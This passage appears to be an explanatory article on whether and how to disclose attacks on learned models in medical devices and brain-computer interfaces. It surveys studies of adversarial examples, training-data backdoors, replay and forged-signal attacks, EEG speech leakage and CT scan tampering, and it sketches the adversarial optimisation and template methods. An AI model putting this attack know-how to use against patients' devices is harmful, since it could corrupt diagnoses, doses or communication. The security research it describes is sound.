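# Responsible disclosure of attacks on AI-based medical devices and brain interfaces

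## Devices, learned models and the vocabulary of disclosure

Responsible disclosure is a practice from computer security in which a person who finds a weakness in a product tells the maker privately, and publishes once a fix exists or an agreed period has run out. The practice developed around ordinary software. Many medical devices and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs, which turn recorded brain signals into commands and sometimes also stimulate the brain) now depend on learned models, meaning software that its makers fit to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Researchers keep finding ways to fool such models, and there is no agreement on whether, when and how they should publish their findings.

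Suppose a university team is studying a headset for electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The headset's software decodes the wearer's brain signals into commands, and the team can make it issue a command the wearer did not intend. No regulator has reviewed the product yet, and the team's paper is ready to publish. Publication would warn buyers and rival makers, but it would also inform anyone who wanted to use the attack. The team could wait for a fix, though there may be nobody who can make one.

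The case is invented, but it closely resembles a published attack. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) took control of a BCI by using radio to inject false brain waves into it. They warned that the same kind of attack could lead to severe misdiagnoses in clinical EEG tests.

### What the learned model does in each device

Most medical devices with learned models analyse images. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,016 devices with learned models by December 2024, and that 76.5% of them were for radiological imaging. The model in such a device receives an image and returns a finding, such as a suspicious area in a mammogram. Other products check endoscope video for lesions or retinal photographs for diabetic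 eye disease. A clinician usually reviews the output before treatment, so a wrong output causes harm mostly by leading to a wrong diagnosis.

Automated insulin delivery has no such pause. It is a closed-loop device, meaning that it measures the body and adjusts its own treatment without a person approving each change. A sensor reads blood glucose, an algorithm chooses a dose and a pump delivers it. According to Mitra and colleagues, the algorithms in the systems on sale in mid-2025 were not learned models, though they expected machine learning to be introduced soon. Some of those systems used model-predictive control, which forecasts glucose from an explicit model of the body. Learned models were already in use outside the pump's control loop, in apps such as d-Nav, which predicts how much insulin a patient needs.

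A similar caution applies to adaptive deep brain stimulators, which treat movement disorders by sending pulses through implanted electrodes and adjusting those pulses to the brain's activity. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) says that they produce steadier symptoms and fewer side effects than constant stimulation because of "algorithmic control". Such an algorithm may be a learned model or a fixed rule that an engineer wrote, and attacks on learned models threaten only the first kind.

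In an EEG headset, the learned model typically sorts short stretches of signal into a few commands or mental states. Implanted decoders receive a cleaner signal and attempt harder tasks. For people with locked-in syndrome or advanced motor neuron disease, speech decoders have replaced letter-by-letter spelling with conversational text and natural-sounding speech. Movement decoders turn the intention to move into commands for a cursor or a limb. China approved the first commercial brain implant in June 2026, according to *ニューロテクノロジーに対する新たな脅威*, a report on new threats to neurotechnology by the security company Recorded Future. The implant lets people with spinal cord injuries move their hands using a robotic glove. Other implanted interfaces were still in clinical trials.

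### One signal from brain to action

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) merged several competing descriptions of how a BCI works into one cycle of five phases. Suppose a person wearing an EEG headset wants to move a cursor to the right and imagines moving their right hand.

1. The brain produces a pattern of activity. Whatever the person sees or hears at that moment can alter it.
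2. Electrodes pick up the pattern as a faint analogue signal.
3. The device converts the signal into numbers and removes as much noise as it can.
4. Software computes features of the cleaned signal, and a learned model (in some devices, a set of hand-written rules) picks the action that the person most likely intended.
5. An application carries out the action. The cursor moves, the person sees it move, and the sight produces new brain activity, from which the cycle starts again.

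Decoding can involve several models in sequence. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* describes three in Brain2Qwerty, a system that reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity recorded outside the skull. A convolutional neural network divides the recording into half-second windows. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, turns the windows into possible characters, each with a probability. A small language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then applies what it has learned about which characters tend to follow which.

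Stimulation follows the same phases in reverse. An application sets a goal, such as stimulating a particular brain region, and software, sometimes a learned model, computes a firing pattern. The device translates the pattern into hardware settings and delivers the pulses. It can also record the brain's response, so stimulation and recording can alternate.

Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, laid this cycle out as a line and treated every component and link as a place to attack. Familiar protections such as encryption suit the wireless connection and the cloud server. They argue that engineers will more often have to adapt those protections or invent new ones nearer the brain, and that security research lags well behind what the devices can do. In the cursor example, the person wearing the headset would see the same wrong movement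 whether a misleading image had changed the brain's response, false waves had reached the recording equipment (as in *Brain-Hack*), or someone had altered the digital signal just enough to cause a decoding error.

### Attacks on learned models, and ordinary software flaws

A typical software flaw is a specific error in code or design that engineers can usually find and correct. In a buffer overflow, for example, the program fails to check the limits of a block of memory, which lets an attacker reach memory that should be out of bounds. A programmer can add the missing check and send out an update.

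An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a learned model give a wrong output. Against the EEG decoder, it would be a recording that looks normal to a technician but that the model reads as "left" when the wearer meant "right". The weakness lies in the boundaries between categories that the model learned from its training data, so there is no faulty line of code to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger.

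CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software weaknesses, stated the problem formally in a public note of March 2020. Suppose a neural network *f*, trained by gradient descent (the standard method of training by many small corrections), gives an input *x* the label *y*. Then, according to the note, one can find an input *x′*, within some small distance ε of *x*, to which *f* gives a quite different label *y′*. This cannot be true for every ε, because most inputs have some tiny neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. It is a security problem because ε can often be too small for a person to notice. CERT/CC recommends training the model on adversarial examples, which makes attacks much harder but does not rule them out, and adds that it knows of no specific practical solution.

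Real attacks can combine the two kinds of weakness. Mitra and colleagues are most concerned about an intruder who exploits a software flaw in a connected camera or glucose meter to feed crafted data to a learned model in another device, without breaking into that second device. They manually reviewed 15 authorised devices and judged 11 susceptible. Patching the camera would close that route but leave the model just as vulnerable to crafted data.

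### Attacks on a product and attacks on a class

The CERT/CC note covers every classifier trained by gradient descent. One of its examples is a March 2019 demonstration, on a closed course, in which stickers on the road made Tesla's Autopilot change lanes. Those researchers attacked a named product, so they had an obvious company to notify. CERT/CC notified no vendors about the note, on the ground that it described no specific instance of the problem. The note's severity score is zero, and every field used to calculate it is blank.

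Many findings about brain interfaces fall between these extremes. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) reports earlier work in which attacks transferred across models, meaning that an input crafted against one model could also fool others. *BrainPhone* (2026) infers what a wearer says and hears from the raw EEG of a consumer headset. The study tested 20 participants on one 14-channel headset model, but the method applies to any headset that exposes its raw stream. The finders could write to the maker of the headset they used, but it is much less clear whether they also owe every other maker a warning, or what those makers could do with one.

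It may also be hard to work out whom a class attack affects, because makers of products that use learned models seldom say which algorithm they use. Mitra and colleagues had to guess the algorithm for eight of the 15 devices they studied.

### The terms of disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a longer process, in which information goes from finders to the organisations that need it and then to the public, ideally with advice on how to reduce the risk. Full disclosure means publishing all details at once, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also lists complete secrecy and limited disclosure, in which the finder announces the weakness but withholds working attack code or other technical details to allow time for a fix.

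An embargo is a period in which those who know of a flaw agree, on trust, to keep it secret. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* calls it an informal agreement among peers and distinguishes it from a non-disclosure agreement, a binding contract that often carries a reward or penalty. A participant may propose a new end date at any time, but the old date stands until the others accept the change.

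The terms "dual use" and "information hazard" come from wider debates about dangerous research. Knowledge or tools are dual-use if they can serve both protection and harm. Adversarial examples are an unusually clear case, because the inputs that fool a model can also be used to train it to resist them. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, even without a working tool. For example, the news that a cheap headset leaks speech might be enough to make a data broker look for ways to exploit the leak. The severity of the hazard depends largely on uplift, the added ability to do harm that a publication gives to someone who lacked it.

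### The parties

The finder identifies the weakness. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* separates the finder from the reporter, who notifies the maker, though in academic research they are usually the same people. The maker, called the "vendor" in the security literature, created the product or maintains it. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, helps the others act together. The deployer has to install the fix. CERT/CC's later documentation adds the exploit publisher, who releases working attacks. A university team that posts its attack code with its paper also takes on this role, perhaps without realizing it.

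International standards treat "deployer" and "user" as the same role, which works for someone updating a laptop. In a hospital, the role is split among several people. Technical staff may install the update, while a clinician reads the device's output and decides how far to trust it. The patient bears the risk and may not know that the software exists. A patient with an implant knows it is there but cannot set it aside until the maker has a fix. A regulator, such as the FDA, decides whether a medical device may be sold.

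An attacker is anyone who would use the weakness to do harm. Security researchers classify attackers largely by what they know about the target. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* follows a scheme in which a white-box attacker knows the model's structure and all its internal values, a black-box attacker knows none of this, and a gray-box attacker knows some of it. Publication can move people from one group to another. Someone who could only probe a decoder from outside becomes a white-box attacker when a paper releases the model.

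### Why many researchers avoid the word "responsible"

"Responsible disclosure" is the older name for coordinated disclosure, and the dispute over the name peaked in July 2010. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) called it emotionally loaded because it makes any researcher who departs from the procedure look improper. Google complained that some vendors had used the principle to delay fixes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. It argued that leaving users exposed for that long could itself be irresponsible.

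Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) appeared in the same month and proposed dropping the term "responsible disclosure". Microsoft acknowledged that its replacement rested on the same premise. The main substantive change was that finder and vendor could release details before a fix if attacks had already begun, a condition outsiders can check. Errata Security (2011), a security blog, praised the new wording, arguing that "vulnerability disclosure" describes a fact while "responsible" expresses an opinion. CERT/CC avoids the word "responsible" for much the same reason. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, finders call it irresponsible to be slow with the patch, and the word offers no way to decide who is right.

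The label also hid a disagreement about who decides when a flaw is made public. According to Microsoft, most vendors defined responsible disclosure to mean that nobody else would hear of the flaw until the vendor issued a patch. In CERT/CC's description, the finder proposes a timeline and may publish when it ends, even if the vendor has not replied. Only the first definition lets a vendor keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never finishing its patch. Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, had already argued that giving vendors a head start works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat.

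*Responsible Disclosure is Responsible* (2010), a post on a personal blog, defended the word "responsible". It agreed that vendors had stripped the phrase "responsible disclosure" of meaning by using it to set every timeline themselves, but argued for reclaiming it. It took the phrase to mean that the researcher makes a best effort to put the end user's needs first, often by telling the maker first. This is a reasonable account of what "responsible" ought to mean, but the word is a poor name for a procedure, because a finder can follow every step of coordinated disclosure and still serve patients badly, for instance by keeping quiet about a weakness that no update will remove. "Coordinated" means only that the parties talked to each other before publication, whether or not they chose well.

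## What published attacks on medical and brain-interface models have shown

*NERVE Attacks* (2026), a preprint that Zahra Tarkhani, Anil Madhavapeddy and colleagues released in September 2026, sorts attacks on BCIs into five types and reports 17 new ones. Together the types cover the whole system, from the headset's radio link to the trained model that reads the signal. Madhavapeddy explained them in a blog post, *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026):

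- Neuro-mimetic forgery. The attacker synthesises a signal that looks like plausible brain activity, without needing any data from the wearer.
- Evasion via desynchronization. The attacker shifts the signal by a fraction of a second, so that its informative part falls outside the stretch the model examines.
- Replay-based hijacking. The attacker records a real piece of brain signal and later sends it again over the wireless link, which repeats the command without the wearer's knowledge.
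- Vein tapping. The attacker exploits ordinary weaknesses around the model, such as unencrypted radio links, missing authentication and model files that any program can read.
- Embedded backdoors. The attacker disguises the trigger as an eye blink, a muscle twitch or interference from the mains.

The team tried its attacks on the brain-interface game from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and operate an ice machine with a robotic arm. According to Madhavapeddy, the team hijacked all three tasks in about eight seconds, using unchanged recordings, modified recordings and fully synthetic signals. In the ice-machine task, a wrong classification tipped the arm over. The wheelchair and the arm exist only in the game, and a real wheelchair might have other safeguards, such as a collision sensor, that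 could limit the damage.

Forging a brain signal used to take some knowledge of neuroscience. To make a decoder register an imagined hand movement, an attacker had to know roughly what that looks like in an EEG. Tarkhani and colleagues found that generative AI makes this easier for non-experts, and Madhavapeddy adds that language models readily supply the physiological values. This matters when deciding how much detail to leave out of a paper, because a reader may be able to recover some of it by asking a chatbot.

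The team found the new attacks using EEGle, an AI-assisted framework for analysing the security of BCIs. They are sharing it with other researchers and developers to help them build safer devices and check existing ones, though it could presumably help attackers too. Madhavapeddy knows of no published protection against desynchronization, and warns that attackers can now easily chain several weaknesses. Some of the chains in the preprint run in under ten milliseconds.

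### How the attacks work

To turn an input *x* with the correct label *y* into an adversarial example, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* that makes the model *f* as wrong as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer, and *ε* limits the size of the change. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal values until the loss is small. An attacker uses much the same mathematics but keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input until the loss is large. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer *t* instead minimizes *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*).

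A photograph stays the same while the attacker computes *δ*, but an EEG arrives as a stream, and the decoder has already acted on a stretch of signal by the time the attacker has seen all of it. The attacker can avoid this problem by preparing a fixed template, a single *δ* that works on nearly every recording from the same person. The attacker chooses the template to give a low total loss across many stored examples, and then has nothing left to compute during the attack. Desynchronization works similarly but makes a small change to the signal's timing instead of its shape.

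An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, each containing a trigger and carrying the label the attacker wants. The model learns its proper task from the other examples but also learns to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Its accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes, so a maker who checks only accuracy will probably miss the backdoor. In EEG, a trigger can be disguised as a blink or mains hum, which appear in so many recordings that technicians learn to ignore them. Tarkhani and colleagues describe a spectrum between triggers that are harder to spot and triggers that work more reliably, which they consider unique to BCIs. Developers also often train a decoder on earlier users' recordings to spare a new user a long calibration, so anyone who can corrupt those recordings could compromise the new user's headset without having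 access to it.

If an attacker replays yesterday's "turn left" signal, the decoder outputs "left", which is the correct reading of its input. Retraining the model would not help, because the device needs a check that the signal is coming from the wearer at that moment. Engineers know how to add this check to a wireless link by having the receiver verify the headset's identity and reject old messages. The check would also stop a forged signal that arrives over that link. A maker who hears privately about either attack can therefore work on a fix before publication, much as with an ordinary software flaw. The maker has no comparable repair for an adversarial example, or for a false signal that enters at the electrodes before any check takes place.

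### Experiments on stored data

The experiments differ greatly in how close they came to a real patient, and much of the work on learned models used recordings other researchers had made years earlier. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller. Spellers are BCIs that let people type by looking at characters on a screen. In the first kind, the rows and columns of a grid flash one after another. When the character the person wants lights up, the brain responds with a P300, a positive swing in voltage roughly a quarter to half a second later. The software finds the row and the column with the strongest response and types the character where they cross. In the second kind, every character flickers at its own rate, and the person's EEG oscillates at the rate of the character they are looking at.

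The researchers, led from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, prepared a fixed template for each character and added it to the test recordings. The flashing speller then produced the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average, whatever the person had meant to type, and the person's own accuracy fell almost to zero. These recordings came from two people, with 100 test characters each. The team repeated the attack successfully on data from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neuron disease. In the flickering speller, the attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of eight people. The other two were somewhat resistant, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to individual differences.

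As a control, the team added random noise of about the same strength, and it had almost no effect on either speller. So the decoders failed because the disturbance was designed to make them fail. It had less than a hundredth of the power of the EEG and was hard to see in a plot of the signal. Neither decoder was unusually weak. The first used a method that had won a public BCI competition in 2015, and both were of the classical, pre-deep-learning type that dominated practical spellers at the time.

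However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The team had the training data and the models, and could add its template to the signal at the right moment. For the flickering speller, it used data from the eight people with the best results out of 35. Nobody was wearing a headset during the attack. A live user would see the wrong letters appear on the screen, and so could notice an attack that is invisible in the EEG. But someone who can communicate only through the speller would have no way to report the problem.

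Later studies relaxed some of these conditions. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) modelled attackers whose changes to the signal must respect physical limits. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), also from Huazhong, replaced the added template with a filter that reshapes the recording. On data sets from three kinds of BCI, the filter worked both to fool a trained model and to plant a backdoor in a new one. The paper calls these attacks "very easy to implement", which is probably fair for the signal processing, but an attacker would still need access to the signal between the electrodes and the decoder, or to the training data.

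The best-documented experiment on a treatment device also used stored data. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) studied apps that predict a patient's blood glucose and suggest an insulin dose. They had a commercial app in mind, DreaMed Advisor Pro, but its maker does not disclose the algorithm, so they attacked a published neural network that does a similar job, using eight weeks of measurements from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model's structure. This attacker can read other data on the patient's phone but can change only the sensor readings, by intercepting them as they are sent to the phone over Bluetooth. The team relied on earlier work to show that such interception is possible.

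The aim was to make the model predict high glucose for a patient whose level was normal or low, since an app might then recommend insulin that the patient did not need. This is most dangerous when the patient's glucose is already low. In those cases, the attack succeeded between 72.4% and 100% of the time during fasting and between 28.0% and 100% after meals, depending on the patient. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients were harder to attack because their richer histories had produced a more robust model, but they did not test this.

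The team required every false sensor reading to lie in the range that counts as high blood glucose. A model that receives high readings and predicts high glucose is doing roughly what it should, and a handwritten formula would probably have gone wrong too. The success rates are therefore good evidence that an insulin app should not trust an unprotected sensor, but weaker evidence of a flaw specific to learned models. The team also tested only the predictions. They calculated no doses and connected no pump, so their warning of a fatal overdose is an inference.

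### Simulated attacks on neurons

Researchers cannot ethically test harmful stimulation on people, so they use computer models of neurons. *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (2020) introduced two attacks. In neural flooding, a hijacked implant stimulates many neurons at once. In neural scanning, it stimulates them one after another, much as an intruder tries each entry point of a computer in turn. *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021) extended the list to eight attacks, all modelled on familiar computer attacks, and compared their effects on spontaneous neural activity. *Neuronal Jamming Cyberattack over Invasive BCI Affecting the Resolution of Tasks* (2021) simulated an attack that suppresses neurons and examined its effect on a task that depends on vision.

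All of this work assumes that the attacker already controls the implant. It estimates the resulting harm but does not address how an attacker would gain control or whether a learned model would be involved. In one respect it is further from clinical conditions than the speller experiments, because it did not use signals from real brains.

### Attacks on consumer headsets

Before NERVE, the same group had found more than 300 vulnerabilities in the software of widely sold headsets in 2022, according to Madhavapeddy. The researchers mounted working attacks on Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI devices. They considered weaknesses in operating systems as well as attacks on learned models, so not all of the vulnerabilities are ways to fool a decoder. They also proposed a defence called information flow control, which tracks how brain data moves through the system and stops programs from sending it where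 it should not go. Madhavapeddy now says this covers only "the systems half of the problem".

Armengol-Urpi and colleagues tested their radio attack on research-grade, open-source and consumer EEG devices, and took over a speller, a drone and a meditation program. This is stronger evidence than a result on stored data, because the false signal had to travel through the air and pass through the device's own processing. The attacker needs a transmitter within range, but no access to the software or network. Encryption does not help, because the false signal enters while the recording is still analogue and the device then encrypts it with the real signal. Better shielding would probably reduce the risk, but a software update cannot add it to existing headsets.

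Attackers can also use machine-learning models of their own. The models in *BrainPhone* were 87.85% accurate at identifying digits the headset wearer spoke and 86.20% accurate for digits the wearer heard, where guessing would give 10%. The attack needs only an ordinary app without microphone permission. Four electrodes on the left front of the head gave better results than all 14. The researchers conclude that cheap headsets with only a few frontal electrodes are no safer than research-grade ones, although they tested this by leaving out electrodes from one headset, not by attacking cheaper products.

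Earlier attacks of this type required more from the victim. In one, which *BrainPhone* describes, the attacker flashed pictures of digits and looked for a P300 response when the victim recognised part of their own PIN. The first guess at a digit was right 20% of the time. Another attack used EEG recorded while people typed their PINs and identified 31% to 48% of the digits. The *BrainPhone* attack needs neither pictures nor typing, but the wearer must first agree to make a short recording of prompted speech, which the app can present as a normal part of device setup.

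The attacker also has to find the digits in the recording. In continuous recordings, the detector caught 77% of the utterances, and 30% of its detections were false alarms. As a rough estimate, if errors are independent, an attacker who knows exactly when each digit occurs would recover a complete four-digit PIN about 60% of the time (0.8785 to the fourth power). An attacker who also had to detect all four digits would succeed about 21% of the time. That is still far better than guessing, and an attacker who waits might capture the same PIN more than once.

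This attack works because phones require permission before an app can use the microphone but not before it reads brain signals. It does not depend on a decoder error. *BrainPhone* therefore proposes countermeasures for operating systems, device drivers and headset makers. A finder who reported the problem only to the headset's maker would miss some of the companies best placed to fix it.

### Hospital networks and authorised devices

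None of these experiments attacked the learned model inside an authorised medical product under the conditions in which patients depend on it, which would be the most realistic test. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) came closest, with an attack on computed tomography (CT) scans of the lungs. It used a generative adversarial network, which trains one model to produce fake images and another to detect them until the fakes are convincing. Within milliseconds, the system could add signs of cancer to a healthy person's scan or remove them from a patient's scan.

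The team tested the altered scans on three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that the radiologists examined 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones. While unaware of the tampering, they diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. The team also tested a lung-cancer screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), the model misdiagnosed every patient in the blind trial whose scan had been altered.

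In a separate part of the study, Mirsky and colleagues carried out a covert penetration test, a staged break-in to check defences, in a working hospital. They intercepted CT scans on the hospital's network and altered them. This showed that an attacker could reach the images in a real hospital, but the screening model in the study was a competition entry, not a product the hospital used. The problem is also wider than machine learning, because the altered scans contained convincing signs of disease or convincing healthy tissue and misled radiologists as well as software. Hospitals and scanner makers could add a digital signature that reveals whether a scan has changed since it left the scanner, which would address the cause without changing the screening model. The researchers posted their source code and data publicly.

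The evidence on authorised products comes mostly from documents. Before their glucose experiment, Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 FDA-authorised devices with learned models, in a precursor to the review by Mitra and colleagues. They looked up each device's type of algorithm, guessing in six cases, and searched the research literature for attacks on that type. They found at least one for every device. They judged that a wrong output could be fatal for eight of the 20, including an insulin-dose predictor and a monitor that surgeons use during spinal operations. They cautioned that an attack on a type of algorithm does not prove that a given product is vulnerable.

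They also looked for ways an attacker might reach each model. IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, takes its images from a camera that came with a Windows 7 computer. Windows 7 had known flaws that might let an intruder alter the photographs. The manufacturer had assessed the security of IDx-DR itself but not of the camera. Elnawawy and colleagues add that medical devices typically receive no routine security updates, and that the vendor had decided not to patch one relevant flaw because it expected most users to move to Windows 10. More than 80% of the manufacturers in the review either documented no security assessment or used methods that the researchers considered inadequate. Some of those that documented no assessment may have tested their products without reporting it in public filings.

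There is even less evidence of malicious use. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no real attack on a blood-glucose management system had been reported, although they pointed to security breaches in other devices, such as pacemakers. The absence of reports is only mildly reassuring, because attacks could go unnoticed. They also wrote that a clinician may struggle to recognise a wrong output, because patients' measurements vary so much and there is often no earlier data for comparison. A patient using an app at home is even less likely to notice, and could easily blame a bad dose on a faulty sensor.

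## How coordinated disclosure works and where it fails for learned models

For a product with a single maker, coordinated disclosure usually runs like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker. If the maker does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC or, for medical devices in the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
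2. The maker confirms the flaw by reproducing it and works out which versions contain it.
3. The maker or the coordinator rates its severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.
4. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to the same problem.
5. The maker writes a fix, or at least finds a mitigation, meaning a measure that makes the flaw harder to exploit without removing it.
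6. The maker or CISA issues an advisory that lists the affected versions and tells users what to do.
7. The finder publishes the technical details.

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. CISA may publish after 45 days if a maker does not respond. Under FDA guidance from 2016, makers of devices already in use should tell customers about an unacceptable risk within 30 days and fix it within 60. These periods are conventions. Other rules determine whether a maker must run a disclosure process.

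CISA also advises makers on running such a process. Its guidance, issued with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands, covers sorting reports from outside researchers, fixing the flaws and assigning CVE numbers, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. The FDA's role is mainly to hold makers accountable for the risk. MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019) notes that makers have to assess the severity of flaws during development and after a device goes on sale.

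Automated defences depend on CVE numbers. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explain that a scanner typically identifies which version of a product is running and looks up the CVE numbers attached to it. When US federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number. A hospital's security staff can therefore easily miss a weakness without a number, even if researchers have written hundreds of papers about it.

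### An ordinary flaw in a medical AI toolkit

MONAI is an open-source toolkit for building AI that analyses medical images. CVEFeed's *Medical Open Network for AI* lists three flaws from September 2025, each with a severity score of 8.8. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* describes one of them. MONAI automatically opened a type of file that can run commands when loaded, and had no safeguard against malicious files. A second flaw involved saved models, which developers often download already trained from other platforms. A malicious model could take over the computer that loaded it.

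The score of 8.8 comes from the CVSS 3.1 formula. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula adds an exploitability figure and an impact figure, then rounds the sum up to one decimal place. The first flaw gets 2.84 for exploitability because an attacker could strike over a network, without much difficulty and without an account, but needed a user to do something first. It gets 5.87 for impact because the attacker could then read, alter or disable everything in the component. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "High" and anything above that as "Critical".

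GCVE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) shows that GitHub, which hosts MONAI's code, reserved a CVE number for the saved-model flaw on 4 September and published the record four days later, on 8 September. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), less than 14 hours after publication the record also had a triage entry listing no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact.

Events did not exactly follow the order of the seven steps. No fixed version was available on the day of publication, although GitLab links to a code change that appears to be the fix. GitLab's entry also includes a working demonstration of the attack, and NVD's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) tags the advisory for the other flaw as containing an exploit. Yet CVEFeed counts no public exploits for MONAI, so such counts may be unreliable.

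Still, somebody could carry out each step. The project's maintainers were responsible for the code, a programmer could replace the unsafe loading function, and a hospital could search its computers for MONAI 1.5.0 or earlier. The search is harder if MONAI is inside a finished product, because the buyer may not have a list of the product's components.

### A weakness shared by most EEG decoders

If a team finds a way to craft small disturbances that make most EEG decoders misread a signal, whichever company trained them, it has no obvious place to report the finding. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, faced this problem when they imagined giving CVE numbers to weaknesses in learning algorithms. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm, is a partial precedent because it has a CVE number for a weakness in its design. But gradient descent, unlike MD5, has no standards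 body maintaining its specification. The closest equivalent to a vendor would be the researchers who first published the algorithm, and Spring and colleagues thought they were a poor fit. The team could write to every headset company it knows, but since few makers disclose their algorithms, many of those letters would go to companies the finding does not affect.

Confirming a flaw is also harder. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that defenders can often tell whether ordinary software has a flaw without exploiting it, which seems less true of learned models. A headset maker might have to run the attack on its own decoder to find out. CSET therefore wants disclosures to include more working attacks. A finder could send one privately to a single maker, but keeping it secret is difficult when it goes to an entire industry.

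The rules for assigning CVE numbers depend on whether flaws can be fixed independently. If a design can be implemented securely, each product that fails to do so gets its own number. If it cannot, one number covers every product that uses the design. Spring and colleagues applied these rules to CERT/CC's 2020 note on gradient descent and concluded that the note qualified for a single number. Several of them and their colleagues still disliked the idea because they thought the problem belonged in a catalogue of general weaknesses, where MITRE already had an entry for inadequate handling of adversarial inputs. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, and this problem had no complete fix. The paper does not settle whether the note should get a number.

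It also considers assigning CVE numbers to each trained model instead. Apple may have set a precedent in 2019, when it improved its face-recognition models to fix a Face ID flaw that had a CVE number. But as of 2020, every known model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every new model would have had an unresolved CVE when it was released. EEG decoders add another complication because developers often tune them to the individual wearer. Two people with the same headset may then have different models, and an attack that works on one may work less well on the other.

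### Severity scores and harm to the brain

CVSS scores are meant to reflect the reasonable worst case, which is hard to define for an algorithm that could be in a toy or a car. When Spring and colleagues scored the gradient-descent weakness, they imagined a remote attacker making a self-driving car crash. This gave the maximum score of 10.0, which they doubted was sensible.

An attack on one EEG speller would score very differently. The CVSS version 3.1 formula gives 5.3 if the attacker has to be nearby, the attack is hard to carry out, and only the typed text is corrupted. It gives 6.1 if the damage counts as spreading beyond the decoder. Both scores are rated "Medium", and neither would change depending on whether the user is playing a game or has no other way to speak. CVSS allows an organisation to adjust a score for its own circumstances, so a hospital could raise it, but a patient at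 home is unlikely to do so.

The CVSS access categories (physical, local, same network and remote network) only partly fit brain interfaces. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) applies them to a typical wireless implant, and they suit its phone app and data connection well. They suit the radio attack in *Brain-Hack* less well, because that attacker never connects to the device.

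Kevin Qi proposes a more thorough change, the Neural Impact Scoring System. It would add five ratings to CVSS version 4.0: biological impact, cognitive integrity, violation of consent, reversibility, and neuroplasticity (lasting changes in how the brain is wired). It matters to patients whether harm ends when the device is switched off, but a score built around data and service outages does not capture this. Version 4.0 lets scorers optionally flag a risk of physical injury, so the gap is widest for mental and lasting effects.

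Qi reports that 94.4% of 102 catalogued attack techniques need the new ratings. The figure is weak evidence, because Qi wrote both the catalogue and the ratings, and no whole number of techniques out of 102 comes to 94.4%. The catalogue also links 77 of the techniques to confirmed or probable therapeutic uses, which makes them harder to score because the same stimulation could treat one patient and injure another.

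### Repairing and updating the decoder

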